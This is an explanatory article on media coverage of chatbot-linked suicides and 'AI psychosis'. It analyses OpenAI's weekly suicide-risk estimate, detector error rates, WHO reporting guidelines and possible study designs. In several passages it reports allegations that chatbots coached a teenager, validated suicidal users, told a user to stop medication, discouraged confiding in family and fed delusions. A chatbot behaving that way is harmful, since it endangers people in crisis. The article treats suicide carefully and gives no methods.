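| Acknowledged an alternative explanation | 4 | 71 |
| Relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots | 34 | 61 |
| Relied mainly on police or medical documents | 1 | 61 |
| Attributed the harm mainly to the AI system's behaviour | 45 | 61 |
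| Described the causal link as "alleged" | 33 | 61 |
| Said that the chatbot "caused" the harm | 5 | 61 |
| Called for regulation | 51 | 60 |
| Mentioned a lawsuit | 42 | 45 |

The coders classed a headline as alarmist if it emphasised danger, catastrophe or imminent threat. They classed another eight headlines as "moral panic" and 16 as neutral.

Of the 61 articles with a coded outcome, 35 reported a suicide and 12 a psychiatric hospitalisation. Articles about minors were more likely to concern a death (19 of 21) than articles about adults (17 of 35). Thirty-eight of the 71 articles didn't say whether the person had a history of mental illness. Twelve explicitly reported one, and eight reported that there was none.

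The clearest failing is the missing helpline, which both WHO and Samaritans recommend including and which an editor could add in one line. The 53 articles counted as lacking one include some where its presence was unclear, but a majority would probably still lack one if those were counted as having it.

The record on causation is more mixed. Chung and colleagues had expected many articles to use causal language stronger than their evidence, yet most said "alleged" and only five said "caused". But the articles seldom offered any other explanation. Many mentioned stresses in the person's life without presenting them as possible reasons for what happened.

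The most important limit of these figures is that they count articles, not cases. If eight newspapers cover one lawsuit over a teenager's death, that death counts eight times. So we can't conclude that 57 percent of the cases were suicides, although the paper's abstract refers to the 61 coded articles as "cases". The finding about minors could also come from a handful of heavily reported deaths.

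The search terms also helped determine the result. They included "suicide", "psychosis", "self harm" and "hospitalization", and one of the extra queries was "ChatGPT suicide". In an article for Stuff (2026), the team wrote that media reports of psychiatric harm from chatbots concentrate heavily on severe outcomes. That may well be true, but a search for severe outcomes would find them even if it weren't. A story about someone who slept badly and withdrew from friends after months of chatting would probably not have appeared.

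All 71 articles appeared between 16 September 2025 and 19 January 2026, although the search covered everything since November 2022. The sample therefore missed the first reports of the best-known case, the lawsuit that 16-year-old Adam Raine's parents filed against OpenAI in August 2025. Coverage in a period with less litigation might be quite different.

Of the 45 articles coded for whether they mentioned a lawsuit, 42 (93 percent) did, but the coders left this entry blank for another 26. If none of those 26 mentioned a lawsuit, the share would be 59 percent. Lawsuits are prominent in this coverage either way, which is unsurprising because they give reporters ready-made material.

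Chung and colleagues coded only a few of the items on WHO's list. They didn't record whether an article described the method, named the location, used photographs of the dead person or quoted their last messages. Chat logs were the main evidence in 34 articles, but we don't know how many articles printed extracts. The study also had no comparison group of ordinary suicide stories, so we can't tell whether chatbot stories follow the guidelines less closely.

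The study also cannot show how common the harms are. Chung and colleagues say they have no denominator, yet they conclude that severe outcomes "appear rare".

### Three stories and the checklist

Comparing individual stories with WHO's list shows some of what the coding left out. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died in February 2025. Months later, her best friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation on Rottenberg's laptop with ChatGPT, which Rottenberg had instructed to act as a therapist. Her parents decided not to sue, and her mother, a journalist, gave the log to NPR.

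| WHO's advice | NPR's story |
|---|---|
| Say where to find help | Gives the 988 lifeline before the story begins |
| Educate with accurate facts | Quotes survey figures, a psychologist and a suicide-prevention researcher |
| Tell stories of coping | Centres on a death |
| Take care with bereaved relatives | Interviews a mother who had chosen to speak publicly, 18 months after the death |
| Leave out the method | Gives none in reporting the death |
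| Leave out the location | Names the town but no specific site |
| Avoid sensational or normalising language | Uses "died by suicide", which WHO recommends |
| Avoid a single cause | Mentions poor sleep, anxiety, job hunting, depression and physical health problems |
| Avoid sensational headlines | Leaves out the word "suicide" but uses "agony" |
| Avoid photographs | Uses a family picture that the family supplied |
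| Leave out details of suicide notes | Prints exchanges from the chat log |

WHO's advice on celebrities doesn't apply here, and a story's prominence and a newsroom's care for its staff can't be judged from the text. NPR did well on most of the other points. It also included details that complicate the case against the chatbot. ChatGPT recommended the 988 lifeline to Rottenberg, though it is unclear whether she contacted it. NPR also reported that the log showed she mostly used the chatbot for ordinary tasks, such as finding recipes, editing her CV and choosing a name for a puppy.

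The headline is less careful because it presents the story as an explanation of what "her death reveals about AI risks". One death can show a way in which a chatbot may fail, but not how often it does. The story also prints parts of a private conversation she had before she died, which may break the rule on suicide notes, depending on what counts as a note.

DRG News (2025) reported on changes that OpenAI announced a week after the Raine lawsuit. The article describes the death in a single sentence, which attributes the claim that ChatGPT "coached" the boy to his parents' lawsuit. There was little need to retell the death in a story about the company's response. The article also includes the 988 number and quotes the family's lawyer, who dismisses the changes as "vague promises to do better".

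*When a chatbot becomes a 'friend'* (Burcum, 2025), a column in the Minnesota Star Tribune, has a restrained headline. The line beneath it presents "a deeply disturbing suicide, allegedly encouraged by ChatGPT" as an illustration of the risks of unregulated AI. A columnist is entitled to argue for regulation, but this line describes a suicide in dramatic language and offers only one explanation for it. The word "allegedly" indicates that the explanation may be false, but it doesn't make the language less dramatic or suggest that there could be other explanations.

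### A chat log as evidence and as a suicide note

*Reporting on Suicide*, from the American broadcast journalists' association RTDNA, describes the subject as a balance between two ethical principles, "truth and accuracy" and "accountability for consequences". In most suicides the public has little need for the details, so leaving them out does little harm. A chatbot case is harder because a company may be selling something dangerous to millions of people, and the conversation may be the best evidence of it. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, written by critics of the AI industry, holds OpenAI "fully responsible for this product" and for the harm it does. Anyone who takes this view will want reporters to publish the evidence.

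A person's last messages to a chatbot fit WHO's description of texts that journalists should not publish. The reasons for the rule also apply, since a reader in similar distress may identify with the writer, and the family may find it painful to see the words in a newspaper. But unlike a suicide note, a chat log also contains a commercial product's replies, and the public has an interest in knowing whether those replies urged the person to get help or went along with the plan.

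Treating the user's messages and the chatbot's replies separately solves part of the problem. The user's messages carry most of the risk of identification and are weaker evidence about the product, so a reporter can usually paraphrase them or leave them out. The chatbot's replies are harder to handle. Those that reflect worst on the company, such as replies that discuss a method or make death sound peaceful, are also the most dangerous to reprint, because publishing them exposes other people in crisis to the same words.

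A description of these replies can tell readers most of what a quotation would. According to a commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025), the complaint in the Raine case cites more than 200 mentions of suicide in the boy's conversations with ChatGPT and alleges that the system gave procedural details and failed to escalate the risk. A reporter can include all of this without quoting the chat. A reporter with access to a full log could also count how often the chatbot suggested a helpline and check whether it did so less often over the months.

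Paraphrase requires readers to trust the reporter's summary, and a company can dispute a summary more easily than its own product's words. A few quotations chosen from 1,800 pages require trust too, because the reader can't see what the reporter left out. A newspaper could ask independent clinicians to read the whole log and publish their assessment. If a quotation is still necessary, it should be short, come from the chatbot, and contain nothing about methods or the appeal of dying.

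WHO advises against quoting suicide notes even when they are already public, and Samaritans' advice on inquests supports a similar position. Some reporters will still feel free to quote a chatbot conversation once a lawyer has filed it in court. Newspaper readers can follow the case without the worst exchanges, though a jury may have to read them to decide whether a company is liable.

### A single cause and a legal claim

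Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* argues that lawyers and pundits can't know that a chatbot was responsible for a suicide when even experts understand suicide so poorly. Psychiatrists who have spent decades on the problem often can't tell which of their patients will attempt suicide. One literature review found that about half of the people who died by suicide had denied suicidal intent in the preceding week or month. Many people in distress now confide in chatbots, so some of those who die will have used one by coincidence.

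This is a good argument against saying that a chatbot killed someone, but a much weaker one against saying that it made a death more likely. Techdirt concedes that some conversations could make things worse for a person already in crisis. Researchers can find out what raises the risk of suicide even if they can't predict individual deaths. For example, research on the Werther effect gives strong grounds for thinking that sensational coverage of celebrity suicides has led to some deaths, though nobody can identify the victims.

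The guidelines are based on the assumption that words can contribute to a suicide. If a newspaper article can do this, it is plausible that months of private conversation with a chatbot can too. But researchers have done more than 100 studies of how media coverage affects suicide, while the evidence from news reports about chatbots is a few dozen cases with nothing to compare them with.

WHO's advice and the families' lawsuits are also more compatible than they seem. In American negligence law, a company's conduct can be a legal cause of a death without being the only one, so a family can claim that a chatbot contributed to a suicide while accepting that illness, isolation or a crisis at school did too. A reporter can set out the claim in full and say that it concerns one factor among several. The chat log can help to confirm or refute a family's claim about the product's behaviour, such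 as that the chatbot discouraged a user from telling his parents, but it can't establish by itself that the chatbot drove him to suicide.

"Suicide is complex" is a fair summary of WHO's advice, but a company can also use it as a convenient defence in court. According to the Psychiatric Times commentary, another factor was more consequential than the chatbot's dialogue in the death of another teenager. That may be right, but it doesn't settle whether the chatbot behaved acceptably. Many people with depression use chatbots, and a product that is safe only for healthy people has a defect worth reporting. Reporters should therefore ask clinicians and relatives about other factors and check official records, and not rely on the company's lawyers. They should also avoid ranking the causes when nobody knows their relative weight.

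### How a story could meet both duties

Much of the conflict disappears when the article is mainly about the product. A headline such as "Lawsuit says chatbot failed a user in crisis" gives the claim and its source without mentioning a method or using the word "suicide". The article can put the helpline first, report the death briefly, and then concentrate on what the chatbot did, what the company knew, and whether anyone outside the company has tested the current version for the same failure. OpenAI and other companies have announced changes since the first lawsuits, and readers learn more from a test of those changes than from another account of the night someone died.

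Repetition is a particular risk with lawsuits because they produce news at every stage, from the complaint to the settlement. WHO advises against repeating a story unduly, even when new information emerges, but reports habitually retell the death for readers who missed the earlier ones. One sentence about the death is enough, as the DRG News story shows, and reports don't need to reuse the photograph.

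Reporters can also replace some of the personal detail with context. In the Center for Journalism Ethics' *Safe reporting saves lives*, the health reporter Aneri Pattani recommends a "more societal look at suicide", which would include wages, job security and housing. Stories about chatbots could examine why people confide in them. Samaritans points to long delays for treatment in Britain's National Health Service. Reporters could also cite OpenAI's estimate of how many users have conversations of this kind, so that readers don't have to judge the scale of the problem from a single case.

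Following the guidelines makes an article less gripping. Nieman Lab's *Stories of resilience may be linked to lower suicide rates* (2022) quotes an admission that safe messaging leaves out the appeal to emotion, "which is what good journalism often does". Some stories will lose readers, and perhaps some of their influence on companies and legislators. Nobody has measured that loss, or whether chatbot stories lead to imitation. But the method and the user's last words are the details that the research gives most reason to worry about, and leaving them out removes little of the evidence against a company.

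Stories about survivors can recover some of the emotional appeal. Many people have suicidal thoughts and don't die, and some of them will have confided in a chatbot. Their stories could have the protective influence that the Papageno research describes, provided they don't mention a suicide method. A story that credits the chatbot with saving the person risks advertising the product. A better subject would be someone who got poor answers from a chatbot, told a friend or a doctor, and recovered. That person can also describe what the chatbot got wrong and decide which parts of the conversation to make public.

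## "More than a million users a week": what OpenAI's suicide figure does and does not show

Reporters had been covering chatbot-linked deaths one at a time when OpenAI published a figure for its whole user base on 27 October 2025. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that around 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The post was mainly about a model update that, by OpenAI's account, had made poor responses rarer, but news coverage focused on the estimate.

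### From 0.15 percent to 1.2 million people

OpenAI published percentages, which others converted into numbers of users. Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, explained the calculation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that month that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, and 0.15 percent of 800 million is 1.2 million.

The calculation is correct, but outlets described the result differently. Dawn's headline, *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT*, leaves out "potential" and "indicators", and so presents possible signs of intent as actual intent. ABC7 News' headline, *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, is too broad. It would include a student who discusses suicide for an essay on Hamlet and a nurse who discusses it to prepare for a training course, both of whom OpenAI's definition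 excludes. The number of people who discuss suicide in that broad sense is presumably well above 1.2 million.

Dawn also called the estimate one of OpenAI's most direct statements on the scale of how AI "can exacerbate mental health issues". That is a claim about causes, but OpenAI had estimated only how many users show signs of distress, whatever the cause. Similarly, the share of a helpline's callers who mention suicide would not show how many the helpline had harmed. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* was more careful and asked whether chatbots trigger or worsen distress.

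In the same post, OpenAI estimated that 0.05 percent of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. This is a share of messages, so multiplying it by 800 million users to get 400,000 doesn't give a number of people. If the average user sent 20 messages a week (an invented number), ChatGPT would receive 16 billion messages, and 0.05 percent of those would be 8 million. We couldn't say how many people wrote them without knowing how many each person wrote. The message figure also covers implicit signs, which the user figure doesn't.

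Adding up the post's categories also counts some people more than once because, as OpenAI points out, some users show more than one kind of sign. OpenAI reported possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of weekly users and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15 percent. Together with the suicide figure, these make 0.37 percent, or about 3 million people if no one is counted twice. Depending on the overlap, the actual number could be as low as 1.2 million.

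### Looking for a newer figure

ChatGPT has grown a good deal since then. CTV News reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had passed one billion active users, and in December DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing Bloomberg, put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 1.2 billion. The 0.15 percent share may no longer hold, because the model, the users and perhaps the detection method have all changed, and OpenAI warned that its estimates "may change materially". Applying that share to 1.2 billion users would give 1.8 million people, but only if it has stayed the same.

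OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a newer figure for the share of users. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports how much ChatGPT has improved on difficult test conversations, but not how many users have such conversations. Test scores can't show that either. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company builds its tests around cases that its models were handling badly, so the error rates don't represent ordinary use. A model that fails 9 percent of these cases may fail a much smaller percentage of actual conversations.

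Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has described a program that scans conversations for signs of suicide risk and shows a banner with sources of help. Its account includes detailed test results but no estimate of how many users see the banner.

An earlier figure would show whether these conversations have become more common, but OpenAI wasn't collecting one. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when the company's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

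The 1.2 million users in the October 2025 figure may be fewer than 1.2 million people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* reports that OpenAI acknowledged double counting in a study, because one person may have several accounts or devices.

### How many users would die by suicide anyway

Some ChatGPT users die by suicide every week, as some people in any group of 800 million would. Estimating how many would die if ChatGPT made no difference requires only the number of users and a base rate of suicide.

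WHO's *Suicide worldwide in 2021* estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide that year. The age-standardised rate, which adjusts for differences in age mix so that years and countries can be compared, was 8.9 per 100,000 people, according to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). At that rate, there would be 71,200 deaths a year among 800 million people, or about 1,370 a week.

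The answer depends heavily on where the users live. Global Issues' *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* (2025) lists WHO's regional suicide rates, which range from 4.0 per 100,000 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa.

| Weekly users | Suicides per 100,000 people a year | Expected deaths a year | Expected deaths a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 million | 4.0 (lowest regional rate) | 32,000 | 615 |
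| 800 million | 8.9 (world average) | 71,200 | 1,370 |
| 800 million | 11.5 (highest regional rate) | 92,000 | 1,770 |
| 1.2 billion | 8.9 (world average) | 106,800 | 2,050 |

Every row is an approximation. The world average includes small children, who rarely die by suicide or use ChatGPT, so the expected rate among users should be somewhat higher. But people too ill or too poor to go online may have a higher risk than those who do. The death counts are also uncertain. According to WHO's *Suicide data*, 97 of the 183 countries covered, with about 61 percent of the world's suicides, lack records good enough to use directly, so their rates come from statistical models. Officials also misclassify some suicides as accidents or deaths of undetermined intent.

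Altman had made a similar estimate in September 2025. He told the interviewer Tucker Carlson that about 15,000 people die by suicide each week, and that if 10 percent of them use ChatGPT, roughly 1,500 may have talked to it first (Fortune, 2025). WHO's figure works out to nearly 14,000 a week, which would lower his estimate to about 1,400.

That is very close to 1,370, but the agreement isn't evidence for either number. About 10 percent of the world's population used ChatGPT at the time, so assuming that users make up 10 percent of suicides is the same as assuming that they die by suicide at the average rate. Neither calculation uses data on actual deaths. Altman also inferred that the users who died had talked to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, but many will have used it only for unrelated tasks.

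Madhyamam's *OpenAI considers alerting authorities over suicidal users* soon misreported his figure, which was for people who die by suicide. It presented 1,500 as an upper limit on how many users discuss suicide with ChatGPT in a week. Within two months, OpenAI's own estimate of the people showing signs of suicidal planning or intent was 800 times that limit.

### A week, a year and a survey

The 0.15 percent figure is hard to compare with surveys of the general population, which usually ask about the past year. Platformer cites one in which 12.6 percent of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That percentage is far higher, but it covers thoughts of suicide among young Americans over a year, while OpenAI's covers suicide plans among users of all ages worldwide over a week.

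The share of people who have suicidal thoughts in a given week can be much smaller than the share who have them in a year. If each of those young Americans had such thoughts in only one week of 2024, about 0.24 percent of the age group would have had them in an average week. If each had them in ten separate weeks, the figure would be 2.4 percent.

OpenAI's weekly figure is consistent with a wide range of yearly figures. If the same 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal planning or intent every week, the share over a year would still be 0.15 percent. If a completely new group did so each week, the yearly share would be 52 times as high, at 7.8 percent, or about 62 million people. The actual share is somewhere in between, and OpenAI could narrow the range a lot by publishing how many of the users it identifies in one week appear again in the next.

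Suicide attempts offer a rougher comparison. WHO says that for each adult who dies by suicide, more than 20 others may attempt it. At 20 attempts per death, 71,200 deaths a year would mean about 1.4 million attempts, or 27,000 a week. OpenAI's weekly figure of 1.2 million is about 44 times that. The gap needn't be alarming, because many people make plans they never act on, and some may plan for months. It may also mean that a large share of the 1.2 million weren't planning suicide.

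Surveys and chat logs also miss different people. Survey researchers ask everyone in their sample about suicide, whereas ChatGPT users have to bring it up themselves, and many people in danger won't. A fair comparison would require asking people of the same ages and countries as ChatGPT's users whether they had planned suicide in the past seven days and whether they had told a chatbot. Without such a survey, we can't tell from the 0.15 percent figure whether ChatGPT users are much like everyone else or worse off.

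### What a rare event does to a good detector

Nobody can read billions of messages, so OpenAI has to rely on automated detection, and it discusses the errors in a footnote to its post. *Precision* is the share of flagged conversations that are relevant, and *recall* is the share of relevant conversations that are flagged. Raising recall usually lowers precision, and OpenAI says it must tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

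Suppose a million people take a test for a disease that a hundred of them have. The test catches 99 percent of the sick and wrongly flags 1 percent of the healthy. It finds 99 of the 100 sick people but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy ones, so fewer than one in a hundred people who test positive are ill.

Suicidal planning is probably more common among ChatGPT users than one in 10,000, so the problem is less extreme, but it remains. Each of the three hypothetical detectors below flags 1,500 people per million, or 0.15 percent.

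| Per million users | Detector with many false alarms | Detector whose errors cancel | Detector with many misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People really planning suicide | 600 | 1,500 | 2,700 |
| Of these, flagged | 480 | 1,200 | 1,350 |
| Others flagged by mistake | 1,020 | 300 | 150 |
| Total flagged | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Precision | 32% | 80% | 90% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Real cases among 800 million users | 480,000 | 1.2 million | 2.16 million |

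The detector with many false alarms wrongly flags only one in a thousand of the people who aren't planning suicide. Yet two-thirds of the people it flags are false alarms, because the group who aren't planning suicide is so large. In general, the real number equals the flagged number times precision, divided by recall, so the flagged number is correct only when precision and recall are equal.

OpenAI may have corrected its estimate for such errors. Its post gives neither precision nor recall, so nobody outside the company can tell which column is closest to the truth. The post reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time, but they were judging whether ChatGPT's responses were desirable, not whether users were suicidal.

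Counting by the week makes false alarms more likely. If a detector wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000, someone who has ten harmless conversations in a week has about a one in 1,000 chance of being flagged, the false-alarm rate in the table's first column. Heavy users would be wrongly flagged more often than light users, so they could appear more suicidal than they are.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens next. Anthropic's program deliberately flags fictional scenarios about suicide as well as possible suicidal thoughts. This is sensible if the only result is that a novelist sees a banner with a phone number, but a count of the flags would be a poor estimate of how many users are in danger. Human review takes more work. In *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, the Pulitzer Center, a journalism non-profit, describes a very small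 team that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to examine. The first detector in the table would flag 1.2 million people each week, about 816,000 of them wrongly.

Calling the police is a more drastic step, and it can frighten or endanger the person it is meant to help. Tuquero found that, as of December 2025, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, for privacy reasons. Altman had told Carlson, however, that involving the authorities could be reasonable in serious cases, especially for minors.

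Missing a user at risk can be worse than raising a false alarm. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reported on warnings that never reached the families they were meant for. A detector built to avoid false alarms will miss more real cases, so a low published percentage could mean either that few users are at risk or that the detector misses many who are.

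### Why this neither clears nor convicts ChatGPT

ChatGPT's involvement in many of the deaths where it appears must be coincidental. If about 71,000 users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect, thousands of them will have used it in their last days, some for homework or a job application and some to talk about how they felt. By December 2025, Tuquero could cite the Raine family's lawsuit against OpenAI and seven more filed in November, not all of them over deaths. Eight lawsuits are too few to suggest, by their number alone, that ChatGPT causes suicides.

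The figures also don't show that ChatGPT has no effect. The 71,200 is the number of deaths to expect if it has none, and nobody has counted the users who actually died. If the true number were 5 percent higher, the extra 3,560 deaths a year would be as hard to detect as the extra emergencies among product B's users.

Even a count of exactly 71,200 suicides among users would not settle the matter, because an average can hide serious harm to a few. If ChatGPT raised the risk of suicide by half for the most dependent 1 percent of its users and lowered it by half a percent for everyone else, expected deaths among the 8 million dependent users would rise from 712 to 1,068, while deaths among the other 792 million would fall by about 352. The total would barely change, so a company could fairly say that its product had no overall effect on suicide, even though 356 people had died who would otherwise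 have lived and their families could fairly blame the product.

The example also contains 352 people whom ChatGPT saved, and they are even harder to find. Someone who felt less alone after a conversation with ChatGPT and called a friend the next day doesn't file a complaint or appear in a database. Altman's figure of 1,500 covers only people who talked to ChatGPT and then died, so his remark that "we probably didn't save their lives" is true of them by definition. The figure leaves out everyone who talked to ChatGPT and lived, whether or not it helped them.

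Reading one case closely doesn't solve this problem. OpenAI says that Adam Raine showed risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him more than 100 times to crisis resources and trusted people. His parents' lawyer says that it validated everything he said. All of these claims can be true. Even the full transcript, which OpenAI has given the court under seal, can't show what would have happened to him without ChatGPT. Researchers need to compare him with other people to learn that.

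### A study that could decide it

The simplest study, comparing suicide rates among people who confide in chatbots and people who don't, would be misleading. People are more likely to confide in a chatbot when they are in distress or have nobody else to talk to, and both raise the risk of suicide. People who confide in chatbots would therefore probably have a higher suicide rate even if the chatbots were helping them. A useful study has to compare people who were equally at risk beforehand.

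Random assignment is the most reliable way to do this. No ethics committee would let researchers assign people to a chatbot they believed to be dangerous, but a developer can randomise the order in which users receive a new safeguard. For example, half the users, chosen at random, could get it in January and the rest in April. If the safeguard works, the first group should have fewer suicide attempts and deaths between January and April. The October 2025 update gave OpenAI a chance to do this. Its published comparison reports how often ChatGPT's responses met the company's own standards before and after the update, but not what happened to users.

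Such a trial would have to be very large, because suicide is rare. Among 1,000 people, researchers would expect about one suicide every eleven years. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent difference in deaths, they would need roughly 430 deaths in the lower-risk group. At the world rate, that means following nearly 5 million people per group for a year. Few hospitals could run a trial of that size, but it would include only about 1 percent of ChatGPT's users. Suicide attempts are at least 20 times as common as deaths, so around 240,000 people per group would be enough to study attempts if researchers could find out who had made one.

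A trial of safeguards wouldn't show whether ChatGPT as a whole does more good than harm, since both groups would be using it. A *case-control study* would be a more practical way to answer that question, because it would need records of hundreds of deaths rather than millions of volunteers. Researchers would use coroners' records to identify people who died by suicide, and match them with living people of the same age, sex and country who have a similar psychiatric history. They would then compare how much the two groups had used chatbots.

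With access to the logs, they could also compare what the chatbot had said to people in each group who had been in similar distress. They might find, for instance, that it had discouraged contact with family more often in conversations with the people who died. But the cause could run the other way, because someone close to death may say darker things and so get worse answers. Sudden changes unrelated to any one user, such as a model update or a long outage, would help to separate the two explanations, because they affect everyone on the same day, whatever state they are in.

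Both designs require linking the developer's logs to the records of suicide attempts and deaths held by health services and coroners. This would need consent from living users and legal protection for the privacy of those who have died. Outside researchers should do the analysis, publish their plan beforehand and be free to report a result the company dislikes. They should also look separately at minors, very heavy users and people who have attempted suicide before, because an average across all users could hide harm to these groups. A developer has reasons to refuse, since plaintiffs would cite a bad result in lawsuits against it.

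Nobody appears to have published a study of this kind, though the nearest attempts have one or two of its parts. Anthropic used privacy-protecting software to analyse a random sample of 4,459,238 Claude conversations from 13 days in April 2025, so scale isn't an obstacle. In coaching, counselling and companionship conversations, people's messages typically became more positive towards the end, which Anthropic took as a sign that Claude doesn't reinforce negative patterns. But people often feel a little better after talking to anyone, or after some time has passed, and a chatbot that agreed with a bad plan might also leave someone in a better mood. The published findings include no comparison group and no information on how users were a week later.

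OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how ChatGPT affects its users and published troubling findings about heavy users in March 2025. According to an article on the MIT Media Lab's website, OpenAI's safety researchers then considered nudging people to take a break during very long sessions, but they weren't sure how hard to press the product team. Three employees said some people at the company considered the study too small and poorly designed. The idea made no progress until months later, after reports of how severely some users had been affected.

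## AI psychosis: from news stories to hospital records

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, usually involving delusions (fixed false beliefs), hallucinations or disordered thinking. "AI psychosis" is a looser label for cases in which someone's delusions begin or worsen while they are talking at length to a chatbot. It isn't a formal diagnosis. A psychiatrist raised the possibility in 2023, the press popularised the label in 2025, and the first counts from large sets of hospital records soon followed. These counts make it possible to check the news stories against evidence that journalists didn't select.

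### A question in 2023, a label by 2025

In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in an editorial whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. A chatbot seems alive even though the user knows it is a machine. Østergaard thought this contradiction could feed delusions, especially if the chatbot went along with far-fetched ideas. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, he had no verified cases, so he made up examples. In one, a user believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying on him through the chatbot. Users and especially their relatives then began writing to him about real experiences, according to his university's article *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*.

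News stories about real people multiplied in 2025. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, a digest from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a New York accountant who, after weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, came to believe that he was living in a simulation. It also describes a mother's complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission that ChatGPT had told her son to stop taking his medication. The agency had received seven complaints alleging that chatbots caused or amplified delusions and paranoia. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) summarises another widely reported case, in which a man with no previous psychiatric diagnosis began by using ChatGPT for his son's assignment and then spent three weeks convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula.

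A social media post by the psychiatrist Keith Sakata helped the label spread. He wrote that in 2025 he had seen 12 people hospitalised after losing touch with reality "because of AI", Dazed reported. He told the news site Mashable that AI may not cause psychosis but can "supercharge vulnerabilities", according to AHCJ's *Health Journalism Glossary*, a reference for American health reporters. Readers who saw only the post would have seen a much stronger claim about causes.

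By September 2025, O'Toole was describing the term as new on a linguists' mailing list (*AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*, 2025). Østergaard had meanwhile written a second editorial, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (2025), subtitled "From Guesswork to Emerging Cases". Most of these cases were known from news media and online forums. Psychiatrists were citing cases reported by journalists, who were in turn citing psychiatrists' concerns, so agreement between the two groups was weaker evidence than it looked.

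### Why critics call it a misnomer

O'Toole's message also included an early objection from James MacCabe, a psychosis researcher at King's College London, who had told WIRED that "psychosis" was a misnomer and that "AI delusional disorder" would be better. MacCabe and his colleague Hamilton Morrin were part of a team that had analysed a set of reported cases. According to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the people in those cases had clear delusions but no hallucinations or disordered thought. The team prefers the term "AI-associated delusions" in its own paper, *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026). The objection is about the accuracy of the term, and someone with delusions alone can still be seriously ill.

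Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, object that the label "AI psychosis" groups patients by what their delusions are about. A conviction that the neighbours are spying, or that a chatbot is conscious, can occur in schizophrenia, delusional disorder and Alzheimer's disease, which may need different treatment. Delusions have long featured the technology of the day. One of the oldest records of schizophrenia, from 1810, describes a man who believed that a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him. Nielsen and Osler's list of the best-known cases of "AI psychosis" includes two teenage suicides, although a suicidal crisis need not involve psychosis.

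They are even more critical of the term "AI-induced psychosis", which they compare to "job loss psychosis". If chatbots could induce psychosis in people who were not already vulnerable, they argue, clinics might see far more cases. This is a reasonable argument against a large effect, but hospitals could easily miss a small effect if the cases were scattered around the world.

Nielsen and Osler concede that a provocative term can draw attention to products released with little regulation and put pressure on companies to add safeguards. Many specialists seem similarly torn. In early 2026 the Society of Digital Psychiatry surveyed its members and received 97 submissions. About 62 percent of those who answered the question called the phenomenon "misleading, but concerning", and only eight people called it "overblown", according to JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis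 Survey Results*.

### A hundred clinicians and a missing wave

In an inquiry the New York Times published in January 2026, more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described overwhelmingly negative experiences with patients' chatbot use, according to *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*, a summary in Becker's Behavioral Health. A forensic psychiatrist in California had evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies the previous year, and in two of them chatbot use had intensified delusional thinking before the crime. A psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center reported seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI, some of whom had no history of mental illness. Clinicians also mentioned benefits, such as a way to practise skills and a non-judgmental sounding board.

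Clinicians' accounts were better evidence than a relative's, because clinicians can take a medical history and compare one patient with many others. But clinicians with a striking case are more likely to answer a reporter's question, and a hundred replies can't show how many other clinicians had nothing to report.

John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, told the Harvard Gazette in *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that news stories about AI psychosis had led him to expect a wave of patients, but it never came. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbot safety, says by contrast that "many clinicians" are seeing users drift into delusions or suicidal crises. Both can be right, since a psychologist known for treating delusions may receive referrals that an ordinary clinic doesn't.

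The digital psychiatry survey can't settle the matter because its published results describe something very different from what it measured. Members were asked whether they had treated anyone whose beliefs or symptoms AI had influenced, but the results describe the third who said yes as having met someone "using AI for mental-health purposes".

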